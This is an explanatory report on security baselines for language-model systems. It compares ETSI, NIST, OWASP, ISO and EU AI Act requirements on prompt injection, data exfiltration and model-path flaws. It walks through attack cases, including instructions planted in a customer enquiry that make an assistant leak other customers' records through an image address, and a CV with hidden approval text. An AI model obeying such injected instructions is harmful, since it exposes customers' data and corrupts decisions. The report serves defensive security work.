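# Security baselines for language-model systems: prompt injection, data exfiltration and vulnerabilities in the model path

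## What a security baseline is and what language models add to the problem

A security baseline is the minimum set of security requirements that every system of a given kind must meet. Organisations write baselines so that they do not have to work out how to protect each laptop, server or application from scratch, and so that buyers and auditors can ask the same questions about every system. Baselines for ordinary computing are well established, but those for language-model systems are much newer. A language-model system is a language model together with the software, data and tools through which people use it, such as a coding assistant or a program that reads incoming email and drafts replies.

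A language-model system has all the security problems of the software around the model. It also has one that ordinary software lacks, prompt injection, in which anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to change what the model does. Prompt injection ranks first and disclosure of sensitive information second on the 2026 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

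### What makes a requirement part of a baseline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets baselines for federal computer systems. In NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a baseline is a predefined set of controls, meaning safeguards, and it serves as a starting point. An organisation picks one of three sets according to how much harm a breach could do. It then adds, removes or adjusts controls to suit its own circumstances, which NIST calls tailoring. (Engineers also use the word for something unrelated. NIST's *control baseline* glossary entry includes the sense of a snapshot of a system's hardware and software at one moment.)

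Risk assessment happens mostly when a baseline is tailored to a particular system. It means working out who might attack that system, by what route, and how bad the result would be. The baseline itself is written before anyone has looked at the system, so it is quick to apply and easy to compare across organisations, but it takes no account of whatever is unusual about that system. An organisation that only meets its baseline has dealt with the threats the baseline was written to address, and possibly no others.

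A security baseline is binding, unlike a list of best practices. *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the rules for a certification scheme run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), requires an organisation to install an update within 14 days of its release if the update fixes a flaw with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. For all other updates with a known, lower severity, the NCSC "strongly" recommends the same deadline but does not require it. It also highly recommends backups without requiring them, so an organisation that never backs up anything can still be certified. A list of advice can grow easily because nobody has to follow all of it, but a baseline has to leave some measures out because every system it covers must meet each requirement.

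Another advantage of the 14-day rule is that an assessor can check it. Two assessors who compare the release date with the installation date should reach the same answer, and NCSC offers an independent technical audit for organisations that want more assurance. Without such a test, a requirement only states an intention. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". An assessor cannot pass or fail a system on that wording until someone decides which attacks count and how many may succeed. ETSI leaves the method of assessment to a companion document.

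Language models make a security baseline harder to assess. The same model can resist one wording of an attack and fail on another, so a test yields a rate for the attacks tried but no guarantee about others. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* states, "Evaluation characterizes behaviour; it does not prove correctness." Testing a requirement that the model ignore malicious instructions can therefore produce a percentage at best, whereas testing a requirement that the assistant's database account be unable to read payment details produces a yes or a no. A workable baseline for these systems will rely as much as possible on accounts, permissions and ordinary code, where an assessor can get a definite answer.

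### Five terms from ordinary software security

Security specialists sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A payroll system loses confidentiality if a clerk reads a colleague's salary without permission, integrity if someone changes the bank account the salary goes to, and availability if the system is down on payday.

*CWE-501*, an entry in the public list of software weaknesses maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes a trust boundary as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes to be trustworthy on the other. The program should check data as it crosses into the trusted side. In MITRE's example, a website copies a username from an incoming request into the visitor's session record before checking that the visitor is logged in. Because the session mixes checked and unchecked data, the programmer loses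 track of which is which, and code elsewhere on the site may mistakenly treat the username as verified.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access the job needs. The NCSC illustrates it with Jody, who opens a malicious attachment while logged in as an administrator. The malware acquires Jody's rights and encrypts all the data on the network. Had Jody been using a standard account, the attachment could still have been opened, but the malware would have reached far less. The rule carries over well to language models because it limits the damage from mistakes that nobody managed to prevent.

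### One request through the records assistant

The records assistant is an invented system, small enough to follow from end to end. Customers write to a company through a form on its public website. The assistant reads each enquiry, looks up the customer's record and drafts a reply, which a member of staff edits and sends. The company runs a downloaded model on its own servers. Suppose a customer writes to complain that a bill went to an old address.

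1. The customer types the enquiry into the web form. Nobody has checked who the customer is, and anyone on the internet could have written the same words.
2. The website's code stores the enquiry in the company's database, next to the customer records. It may sit there for hours.
3. A member of staff opens the enquiry in a browser and clicks a button to get a draft. The click goes to the gateway, a server that checks the staff member's login, caps the number of requests and passes this one on.
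4. Application code assembles the prompt. It fetches the enquiry from the database and joins it to the developer's standing instructions, which set the tone of the reply and describe the lookup tool.
5. The chat template, a small file of formatting rules that usually comes with the model, turns these pieces into one continuous text. Special markers in the text show where the developer's instructions end and the next message begins.
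6. The inference server, the program that loaded the model file into memory when the service started, cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds them to the model.
7. The model computes a likely next token, over and over, until its output is complete. On this first pass the output is a request, in an agreed format, to look up customer 4127.
8. Application code recognises the format and carries out the tool call. It runs the lookup under the assistant's own database account and adds the record to the prompt. Steps 5 to 7 run again, and this time the output is a draft reply.
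9. The draft travels back to the staff member's browser, which displays it as formatted text, along with any links and images in it.

The model path is every component that a request, the content read to answer it and the response pass through, including the model file and the software that loads it. In the records assistant, it includes everything from the web form to the browser. The term is a convenience that the standards do not define, although the OWASP AI Exchange briefly mentions a "request path" in much the same sense. It also warns against treating "the AI" as a single component, because a finding about the model does not automatically hold for the application, the tools or the deployment around it. At step 7, for instance, the model only produces text, and any effect on the world comes from other code that acts on that text.

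The walk also shows who is responsible for each part of the system. If the company had rented a hosted model, the supplier would run the model and its servers, but the company would still be responsible for the prompts, the retrieved data, the tool permissions and the handling of the output. The OWASP AI Exchange advises organisations to record responsibility for each component, since one product often mixes hosted and self-run models. If a baseline names no owner for the chat template, for example, probably nobody will have checked it.

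The records assistant starts to differ from a payroll system at the trust boundary. The enquiry is untrusted content, meaning anything the model reads that someone outside the trusted group could have written. It remains untrusted when stored in the company's database, but by step 4 it arrives from an internal source, and a programmer could easily forget where it came from. Application code then joins it to the developer's instructions in one text, the kind of mixing MITRE warns about. In ordinary software, the programmer would validate the data or keep it separate from the instructions. The NCSC's David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no complete equivalent, because they handle both instructions and data as tokens to continue from. A baseline for language-model systems therefore has to assume that the trust boundary is imperfect,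 and someone has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk left after the controls are in place.

### A misled model, a data leak and a faulty component

People often treat three separate security problems in these systems as one. The first is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content that the model later reads, such as an email, a web page or a database record. An attack through the records assistant's public form would be indirect, because a staff member starts the request and the attacker never interacts with the model directly.

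Prompt injection can do harm by itself. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate who hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the trick works, it compromises the integrity of the hiring decision, even though no data has left the recruiter's system and every component has run as its programmers intended.

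Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of a system to an attacker. The problem long predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Exfiltration can happen without anyone misleading the model or exploiting a bug in the code. For example, a thief with a stolen staff password could log in to the records assistant, ask about one customer after another and copy the answers, while the model followed its user's instructions as it should.

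A model-path vulnerability is a security flaw in one of the components, as distinct from the model's own tendency to be misled. Suppose a bug in the code that reads incoming requests lets a malformed request crash the inference server. Staff get no drafts until someone restarts the server, but the model never processes the request and no customer data leaks. The server's developers can fix the bug with a patch. No equivalent fix exists for prompt injection, so a cleverly written enquiry can still mislead the model even on the patched server.

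In jailbreaking, a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model for their own use, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker in a prompt injection usually wants to turn the system against somebody else, or to use its access to data and tools. The two are harder to tell apart when the attacker is also the user. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists jailbreak prevention separately from the detection of prompt injection, but counts bypassing a model's safety constraints among the aims of direct prompt injection. A member of staff who coaxes the records assistant into writing obscene verse embarrasses the company, whereas a stranger who manipulates it through the web form may be after the customer records.

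The three problems are most damaging in combination. GitLab, a platform where programmers keep code and track tasks, had a flaw that meant an attacker could use prompt injection to exfiltrate the contents of a private task entry, according to the record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A more recent case, in Amazon's coding agent Kiro Web, combined a manipulated model with a faulty component. Until the end of October 2026, Kiro Web mishandled markup in the content it processed. The record held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes how an outsider with no account might have run commands in a subscriber's development environment by getting the agent to repeat crafted content back to the user. The record links the attack to agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next, so the choice of model affected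 whether an attacker could reach the flaw. Amazon has fixed the flaw, and the record notes no known exploitation.

A combined attack on the records assistant might start with an enquiry that contains planted instructions. The model follows them, requests the records of several other customers and writes a draft containing an image whose web address includes their details. When the member of staff opens the draft, the browser fetches the image and so sends the details to the attacker's server. The lookup tool and the browser have both worked normally. Jody's lesson applies here too. If the application code had allowed only one record per enquiry, the same injection would have exposed one customer at most.

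Four public schemes give people a common language for flaws like these. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) keeps one numbered record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, which, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, lets security staff be sure they are discussing the same issue. The GitLab flaw is CVE-2024-3303. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw rather than individual ones; version 5.0 came out in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Prompt injection is CWE-1427, which MITRE defines by the way a product builds its prompts. The US National Vulnerability Database attaches a CWE type to the CVE records it processes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the score of 7 in the NCSC's 14-day rule is a CVSS score. The KEV catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists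 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, so a team that cannot apply every patch at once can start with those.

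## What existing cybersecurity standards already require

A company that needs a baseline for the records assistant can start from an existing standard. At the end of 2026, the best candidate is probably EN 304 223, a European standard that ETSI published in December 2025. Unlike its American counterpart, it is finished, and it assigns nearly every duty to somebody. But its requirement that systems "withstand" attacks gives an assessor nothing definite to check, and none of its requirements mentions prompt injection or data leaving through a model's answers. The company would have to add requirements for both, and it can borrow some of the wording from much older general security standards.

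### Who has to do what under EN 304 223

The text began as a voluntary code of practice from the UK government. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and into a full European standard that December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. It remains voluntary for companies. Of its two companion documents, TR 104 128 gives examples of how to implement the provisions, and TS 104 216 covers conformance assessment.

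The standard has 13 principles in five phases, which follow an AI system from first plans to disposal:

- **Secure design:** raise awareness of threats (principle 1), design for security as well as performance (2), evaluate threats and manage risks (3), enable human responsibility (4).
- **Secure development:** identify and protect assets (5), secure the infrastructure (6), secure the supply chain (7), document data, models and prompts (8), test and evaluate (9).
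- **Secure deployment:** communicate with users and other affected people (10).
- **Secure maintenance:** supply updates and patches (11), monitor the system's behaviour (12).
- **Secure end of life:** dispose of data and models properly (13).

These principles are divided into 72 numbered provisions. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation that ignores a "should" can still conform. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall". Awkwardly for language models, only three of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring are requirements.

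Three kinds of organisation have most of the duties. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator deploys it and keeps it running. A Data Custodian controls who may use the data and protects their integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The company behind the records assistant holds all three, because it built a system around a downloaded model, runs that system, and decides who can see the customer records. The laboratory that released the model is also a Developer, but ETSI concedes that some Developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models. A company that downloads a model for free usually has no contract that lets it demand anything from the laboratory, so it will have to do some of the laboratory's share itself or leave it undone.

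The staff who read the drafts are End-users, whom the standard mostly treats as people to inform and protect. Customers who write in through the web form do not fit any of the roles well, and neither does an attacker posing as a customer.

### The provisions that matter most for language models

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires both Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems withstand attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. An enquiry with planted instructions fits that definition, so the standard covers prompt injection by implication.

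Provision 5.1.2-6 is more useful to an assessor. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its permissions there must be "only provided as required for functionality" and someone must assess their risk. This applies least privilege to the model's side of the connection. An assessor of the records assistant can list what its database account is able to read, ask why it needs each item, and fail the system if nobody can explain why it needs payment details. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 similarly requires developers to manage the risk from model functions that the system does not need, such as reading images in a system that only handles text.

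Under Provision 5.1.3-2, a Developer who cannot resolve a threat has to tell the System Operator, who can then include it in their threat modelling. The System Operator has to tell the End-users. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the message describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. The provision suits prompt injection well, because no patch removes it. But the warning may not help the person who receives it, because a member of staff at the company could know about planted instructions and still open a draft containing an image address that sends customer details to an attacker.

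The standard lets the operator decide much of how to respond to such a threat. Under 5.1.3-1.3, the operator has to apply controls to the risks it has found, but may weigh their cost against its "corporate risk tolerance". ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after controls are applied. The standard does not require a named person to accept that risk, which seems a strange omission given how much of it is about assigning responsibility.

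Where an organisation relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, 5.1.4-3 requires technical measures to support that oversight. A staff member checks each of the records assistant's replies before sending it, but this check comes too late to stop the image attack because the browser fetches the image as soon as the draft opens. The company could satisfy 5.1.4-3 by showing drafts as plain text until the staff member has read them.

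The supply-chain provisions under principle 7 fit the downloaded model well. Developers and System Operators must follow secure supply-chain processes (5.2.3-1). A System Operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must give a written justification, such as the lack of another supplier (5.2.3-2), and must add mitigating controls and a risk assessment (5.2.3-2.1). Developers and System Operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use (5.2.3-3), so the company could not rely only on the laboratory's published test results.

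ETSI provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. An operator can compare hashes to check that its copy of the model is the one the developer released. The comparison cannot reveal a flaw or hidden behaviour that was already in the file at release. ETSI does not explicitly tell operators to make this comparison, although 5.2.1-2 requires organisations to "authenticate" their assets. It is also unclear whether "model components" includes the chat template, and a baseline should settle both points.

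Provision 5.2.2-4 requires Developers and System Operators to publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". An outsider who finds a flaw in the records assistant would then know where to report it. The provision sets no deadline for a reply and does not specify whether a successful prompt injection counts as a vulnerability.

**Testing.** Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1), and System Operators must test again before deployment (5.2.5-2). Using independent testers is only a recommendation. So is 5.2.5-4.1, the provision closest to describing prompt injection, under which Developers should check that a model's outputs do not give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system". This covers a member of staff who types hostile instructions into the assistant, but not a stranger who plants them in the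 web form, because the stranger is neither an operator nor a user.

The standard requires Developers to supply security updates "where possible" and tell System Operators about them, and System Operators have to pass them on to users (5.4.1-1). Where no update is possible, Developers need a contingency plan (5.4.1-1.1). The standard has no deadline comparable to the NCSC's 14 days, so an assessor could not easily fail a company that took six months to supply an update. Operators also have to log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1), but analysing the logs for anomalies and security breaches is only a recommendation (5.4.2-2), so a company could conform without ever reading them.

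### What EN 304 223 leaves out

The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but none of its 72 provisions uses the term. Provision 5.1.3-1 gives three examples of attacks that an organisation should consider: data poisoning (planting bad material in the training data), model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three concern training data and have little to do with how an attacker would use the web form, but a hurried company might well consider only these.

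The standard has a similar gap on data exfiltration. It requires organisations to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) and recommends checking that outputs do not let users reconstruct the training data or non-public parts of the model (5.2.5-4). The customer records are not training data, and the assistant is authorised to look them up for each enquiry. The danger is that the records could then leave through the model's output. No provision requires or recommends that the company list its outbound channels, the routes by which a model's output can carry data out, such as links and image addresses.

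The provisions also don't specify how many attacks an operator must try when testing a system, or how many successful attacks are too many. ETSI's omission is understandable, because the same 16 pages have to cover image classifiers, credit-scoring models and chatbots, and one threshold could hardly suit them all, but a baseline for a single kind of system can be more specific.

### The American route through SP 800-53

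NIST is instead adapting controls that organisations already use. SP 800-53 is its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and the three federal baselines draw on it. These baselines are mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for private companies. To fit the catalogue to AI, NIST is writing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls and guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. Overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, reword them and add guidance, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. They can also fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

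In October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean that the project now focuses on more powerful systems. According to NIST's main page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, documents from before the order keep their old wording, so anyone looking for the project's documents needs to search for both names.

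That page lists five planned use cases, and the first is the one that fits the records assistant: adapting and using a generative system as an assistant. The others are predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. As of 2 December 2026 the overlay for assistants had not appeared, even as a draft. The US material that does exist is preliminary:

- the concept paper for the overlays, from August 2025;
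- an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, from January 2026;
- a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025;
- a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, from November 2026.

NIST's overlay series is running late. In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned to release public drafts of the overview volume (NISTIR 8605) and the predictive overlay (8605A) by the third US fiscal quarter, which ended in June, with the generative AI volume (8605B) to follow. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive overlay that summer and the one for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The article gave no separate date for the generative overlay. NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027, so a company that needs a baseline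 now cannot wait for it.

In the outline, NIST starts from its taxonomy of attacks and matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have and tailors the rest to the use case. Each entry in the finished overlay would give the control's number, whether it belongs to the ordinary baseline, when in the system's life it applies, and which attacks it addresses. An engineer could then trace a requirement back to the attack that justifies it, which is hard to do with EN 304 223.

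One of the two scenarios in the outline is a model that screens job applicants' CVs, similar to the recruiter's system that received a CV with hidden instructions. Several of the controls NIST selected or proposed for predictive AI would also suit the records assistant. SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, covers the gap ETSI left, and SI-15, Information Output Filtering, could apply to links and images in the drafts. SR-04, Provenance, and SR-11, Component Authenticity, are relevant to the downloaded model. However, none of the three federal baselines includes SC-07(10), so an organisation gets it only by choosing to add it or through an overlay.

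Other controls need more rewriting. SI-10, Information Input Validation, covers checks that input has an acceptable form, such as the right length and characters. An enquiry with planted instructions can pass all of these checks because it is a properly formed message in ordinary English. SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which the records assistant cannot do because its job is to read messages from strangers. Least privilege, AC-06, also needs care. NIST's draft guidance for it starts with keeping the model available only to authorised people, then limits the access rights of "users, services, models, and pipelines". The inclusion of "models" matters most here because the company mainly has to restrict what the model can reach.

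The Cyber AI Profile works at a more general level, applying NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary scheme based on outcomes an organisation should achieve, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first directly concerns the records assistant. The paper describes the overlays as the "implementation-focused" part of the work, so a baseline writer would use the Profile to set priorities and take the controls from the overlays. The preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). In mid-November 2026 NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

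The newest document, a draft edition of the attack taxonomy, may matter most for the overlays because they start from that taxonomy. In announcing the draft, NIST (2026) said it focuses on attacks on agents and the defences against them, and includes a new index of such attacks. Comments close on 18 December 2026. The overlay outline used the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revisit some of its matching.

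### OWASP, ISO and the EU AI Act

Buyers and auditors will probably ask about several other documents. These differ greatly in legal weight, so a supplier's claim to "comply with" all of them is imprecise.

The OWASP lists are guidance, useful for checking that a baseline has not missed a threat, but no one can be officially certified as complying with them. ETSI cites a related project, the OWASP AI Exchange, under ten of its 13 principles, but only as background reading that is not required for conformance.

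ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is a certifiable standard for managing information security. An outside auditor checks that the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to treat them and reviews the results. An annex lists 93 controls, including one on preventing data leaks (8.12) and one on technical vulnerabilities (8.8), and the organisation may leave out any control if it can justify doing so. A certificate therefore shows that a process exists, but an organisation might still pass if its risk assessment never considered prompt injection.

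ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, does much the same for the management of AI as a whole. It is also certifiable, and it covers security alongside matters such as responsibilities, data quality and the effects of a system on people. A buyer can learn from a 42001 certificate that the supplier governs its AI systems in an organised way, but learns very little about what a malicious prompt could do to one of them.

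ISO/IEC 27090 should be closer to the subject, since it specifically addresses security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025. Because it is written as guidance, organizations could not be certified against even the finished text.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs arguably include prompt injection, though the article does not name it. The recruiter's CV-scoring system would normally be high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. An assistant that drafts replies about billing addresses probably would not be.

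Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not yet bind anyone, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. Following EN 304 223 may help a company prepare, but ETSI cites the Act only as an informative reference and does not promise that conformance will satisfy Article 15. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately sets deadlines for manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities.

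The table compares the documents on the baseline's four subjects. It leaves out ISO/IEC 27090 and the Cyber AI Profile, which sets outcomes and leaves the controls to the overlays.

| Document | Status | Prompt injection | Data exfiltration | Model-path flaws | Vulnerability disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Finished voluntary standard | In the introduction only; covered by implication in 5.1.2-2 | Access to data covered; outbound channels not | Supply chain, hashes and patches, without deadlines | Published policy required |
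| SP 800-53 | Finished catalogue; baselines binding on US federal agencies | Not named; least privilege limits the damage | SC-07(10), but in no baseline | Scanning, integrity and provenance controls | Public reporting channel, RA-05(11) |
| NIST overlay for assistants | Not yet published | – | – | – | – |
| OWASP list for language-model applications | Guidance | First-ranked risk | Disclosure of sensitive information, ranked second | Supply chain, in the 2025 edition | Outside its scope |
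| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certifiable standard | Not named; depends on the risk assessment | Control 8.12, if selected | Control 8.8, if selected | No published policy required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Not named | No specific control | General supplier and monitoring controls | Channel for reporting adverse impacts |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not named; arguably covered | Attacks on confidentiality | Resistance to exploitation of vulnerabilities | Not in this article |

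### Extending a general standard or writing a separate one

NIST argues that SP 800-53 should extend to AI because the security of an AI system is "closely intertwined" with that of the computers it runs on, and because many organisations already have people and procedures for applying the controls and checking that they work. It expects the methods for AI to be similar to those for any other software. Washington Technology quoted Pillitteri making the same case, saying "It's not a rip and replace". This largely holds for the records assistant, where the web form, database, login check and browser are all ordinary software. A company that secured only the model would leave most of the model path unprotected.

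NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays has already put in place its moderate baseline, the middle of three sets of controls, meant for systems where a breach would do serious harm. That is a fair assumption for a federal agency, but a small company with only a Cyber Essentials certificate would have a lot of work to do before it reached the first AI control. NIST has asked for alternatives and may change the assumption.

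The case for a separate standard is that some of the problems are new. ETSI justifies its own standard, EN 304 223, by the "distinct differences" between AI and traditional software. Input validation is one example. The general control works only if bad input looks different from good input, and tailoring cannot make that true of an enquiry in plain English. A separate standard can also divide duties between the maker of a model and the company that deploys it. SP 800-53 has controls for suppliers, but the duty in EN 304 223 to pass on a threat that nobody can fix suits prompt injection better.

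A separate AI standard can also leave out protections that general standards already include. EN 304 223, the AI standard, has no equivalent to SP 800-53's control against exfiltration, and it sets no patching deadline, unlike the NCSC's general scheme. Much of EN 304 223 is ordinary security, such as an asset inventory, a disclosure policy, logs and an incident plan, and ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. The worst outcome would be for a company to treat the AI standard as a replacement and stop applying its usual rules to the underlying servers.

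The case for extension is stronger for everything except the model's handling of untrusted text and the division of duties around it. For the records assistant, the sensible arrangement is to keep whatever general baseline the company already follows, apply EN 304 223 on top of it, and treat these additions as requirements:

1. The threat assessment under 5.1.3-1 covers direct and indirect prompt injection, and counts every enquiry as untrusted content even after the company has stored it.
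2. The company lists every outbound channel and blocks the ones it does not need, following SC-07(10).
3. The 14-day deadline for serious flaws applies to the whole model path, including the inference server and the software that loads the model file.
4. The operator checks the hashes of the model file and the chat template before loading them.
5. The tests required by 5.2.5 include prompt injection through the web form, with a limit on the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) that the company sets in advance.
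6. The disclosure policy states whether the company accepts reports of prompt injection.
7. A named person accepts or refuses the residual risk in writing.

Most of these adapt existing wording. The limit in the fifth is the exception, because none of the standards in the table includes a figure to copy.

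## Prompt injection and the defences that work inside the model

A company that sets its own limit on successful prompt injections cannot realistically choose zero. Several defences make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, and the best models of 2026 resist nearly all attacks in their makers' tests when the attacker gets only one try. But attackers who can keep trying still succeed some of the time. A baseline should require these defences because they stop many attacks, but it should also assume that an injection will eventually get past all of them.

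### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

When the records assistant drafts a reply, the developer's instructions and the customer's enquiry reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the sequence through many layers of arithmetic in which earlier tokens affect how it processes later ones. Sentences from the enquiry and the developer go through the same arithmetic. The chat template separates the two with markers, which are also tokens. These make the model more likely to obey the developer and treat the enquiry as information, but they don't prevent it from also obeying instructions in the enquiry.

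Nothing inside a model checks whether the source of a request has the right to make it. An operating system does check this, so if a standard account tries to change a protected file, the system refuses, however the request is worded.

Prompt injection does not require malicious text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., Microsoft, 2024) describes "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on instructions written for a human reader. For example, a customer of the records assistant might paste in an old letter that asks a clerk to forward the whole file to a solicitor, and the model might try to do it.

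The same paper compares the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same wire as the conversation. Callers learned to imitate the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach. The problem is worse for language models because their instructions and data are both ordinary words. Hines and colleagues found the idea of a separate channel for instructions compelling, but saw no straightforward way to build one with the common architectures of 2024.

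### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a surname box can change what the command does. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as a value whatever it contains.

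In a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C warns security staff against assuming that prompt injection has a similar fix. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. SQL injection has a complete fix because a database engine handles commands and values differently.
2. A language model has no such difference to enforce, since all it does is predict the next token.
3. Current defences try to lay the distinction over a technology that does not make it.
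4. Developers can therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, but may never remove it.

The claim about databases is sound, although people did not always use the fix. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk.

The same arithmetic applies to all the text in a model's input, but developers train models to give more weight to some sources than to others. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data reinforce this habit, because conversations in those data usually show a model obeying the developer's message. This preference for the developer's text is a learned tendency that can fail, whereas a parameterised query works every time.

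A new architecture might do better. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a model that embeds the same word differently depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. The application labels the text according to its source, so an attacker could not change the label by rewording the text. This is a serious reply to the NCSC because it builds the distinction into the model's first step. However, the later layers still have to learn how to use it, and nothing forces them to disregard a persuasive passage labelled as data.

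Even if labels correctly identified every request that came from a customer, the model would still have to judge whether to carry it out. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but the records assistant has to understand an enquiry to respond to it. "Please send my bills to the new address" is a request inside the data, and a useful assistant acts on it.

The NCSC's conclusion is a well-supported forecast, not a proof, and David C words it that way ("may never"). It would be unwise for a baseline written in 2026 to assume the forecast is wrong. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model stays confusable, and the damage depends on what the model's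 tools allow.

### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, the method Hines and colleagues introduced, changes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and adds a warning to the developer's instructions. They tried three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, so that the signal continues throughout.
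- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which capable models can read.

To test them, the researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, a warning alone made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

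An attacker who learns the delimiters can include them in the attack, so Hines and colleagues advise against using the delimiter version. Datamarking that relies on the spaces between words fails against text without spaces. Even encoding can backfire if the scheme is a simple letter-swapping cipher, because an attacker can scramble the attack in advance so that the system's encoding unscrambles it. To protect against leaked markers, Hines and colleagues suggest picking a new one at random for every request. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 30, an attacker has about one chance in 24 million of guessing it.

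It is not clear why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text. If that is the main reason spotlighting works, it helps more by garbling phrases that models tend to obey than by telling the model where text came from. According to the paper, this protection is likely to be weak in some languages.

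### Training models to rank instructions by source

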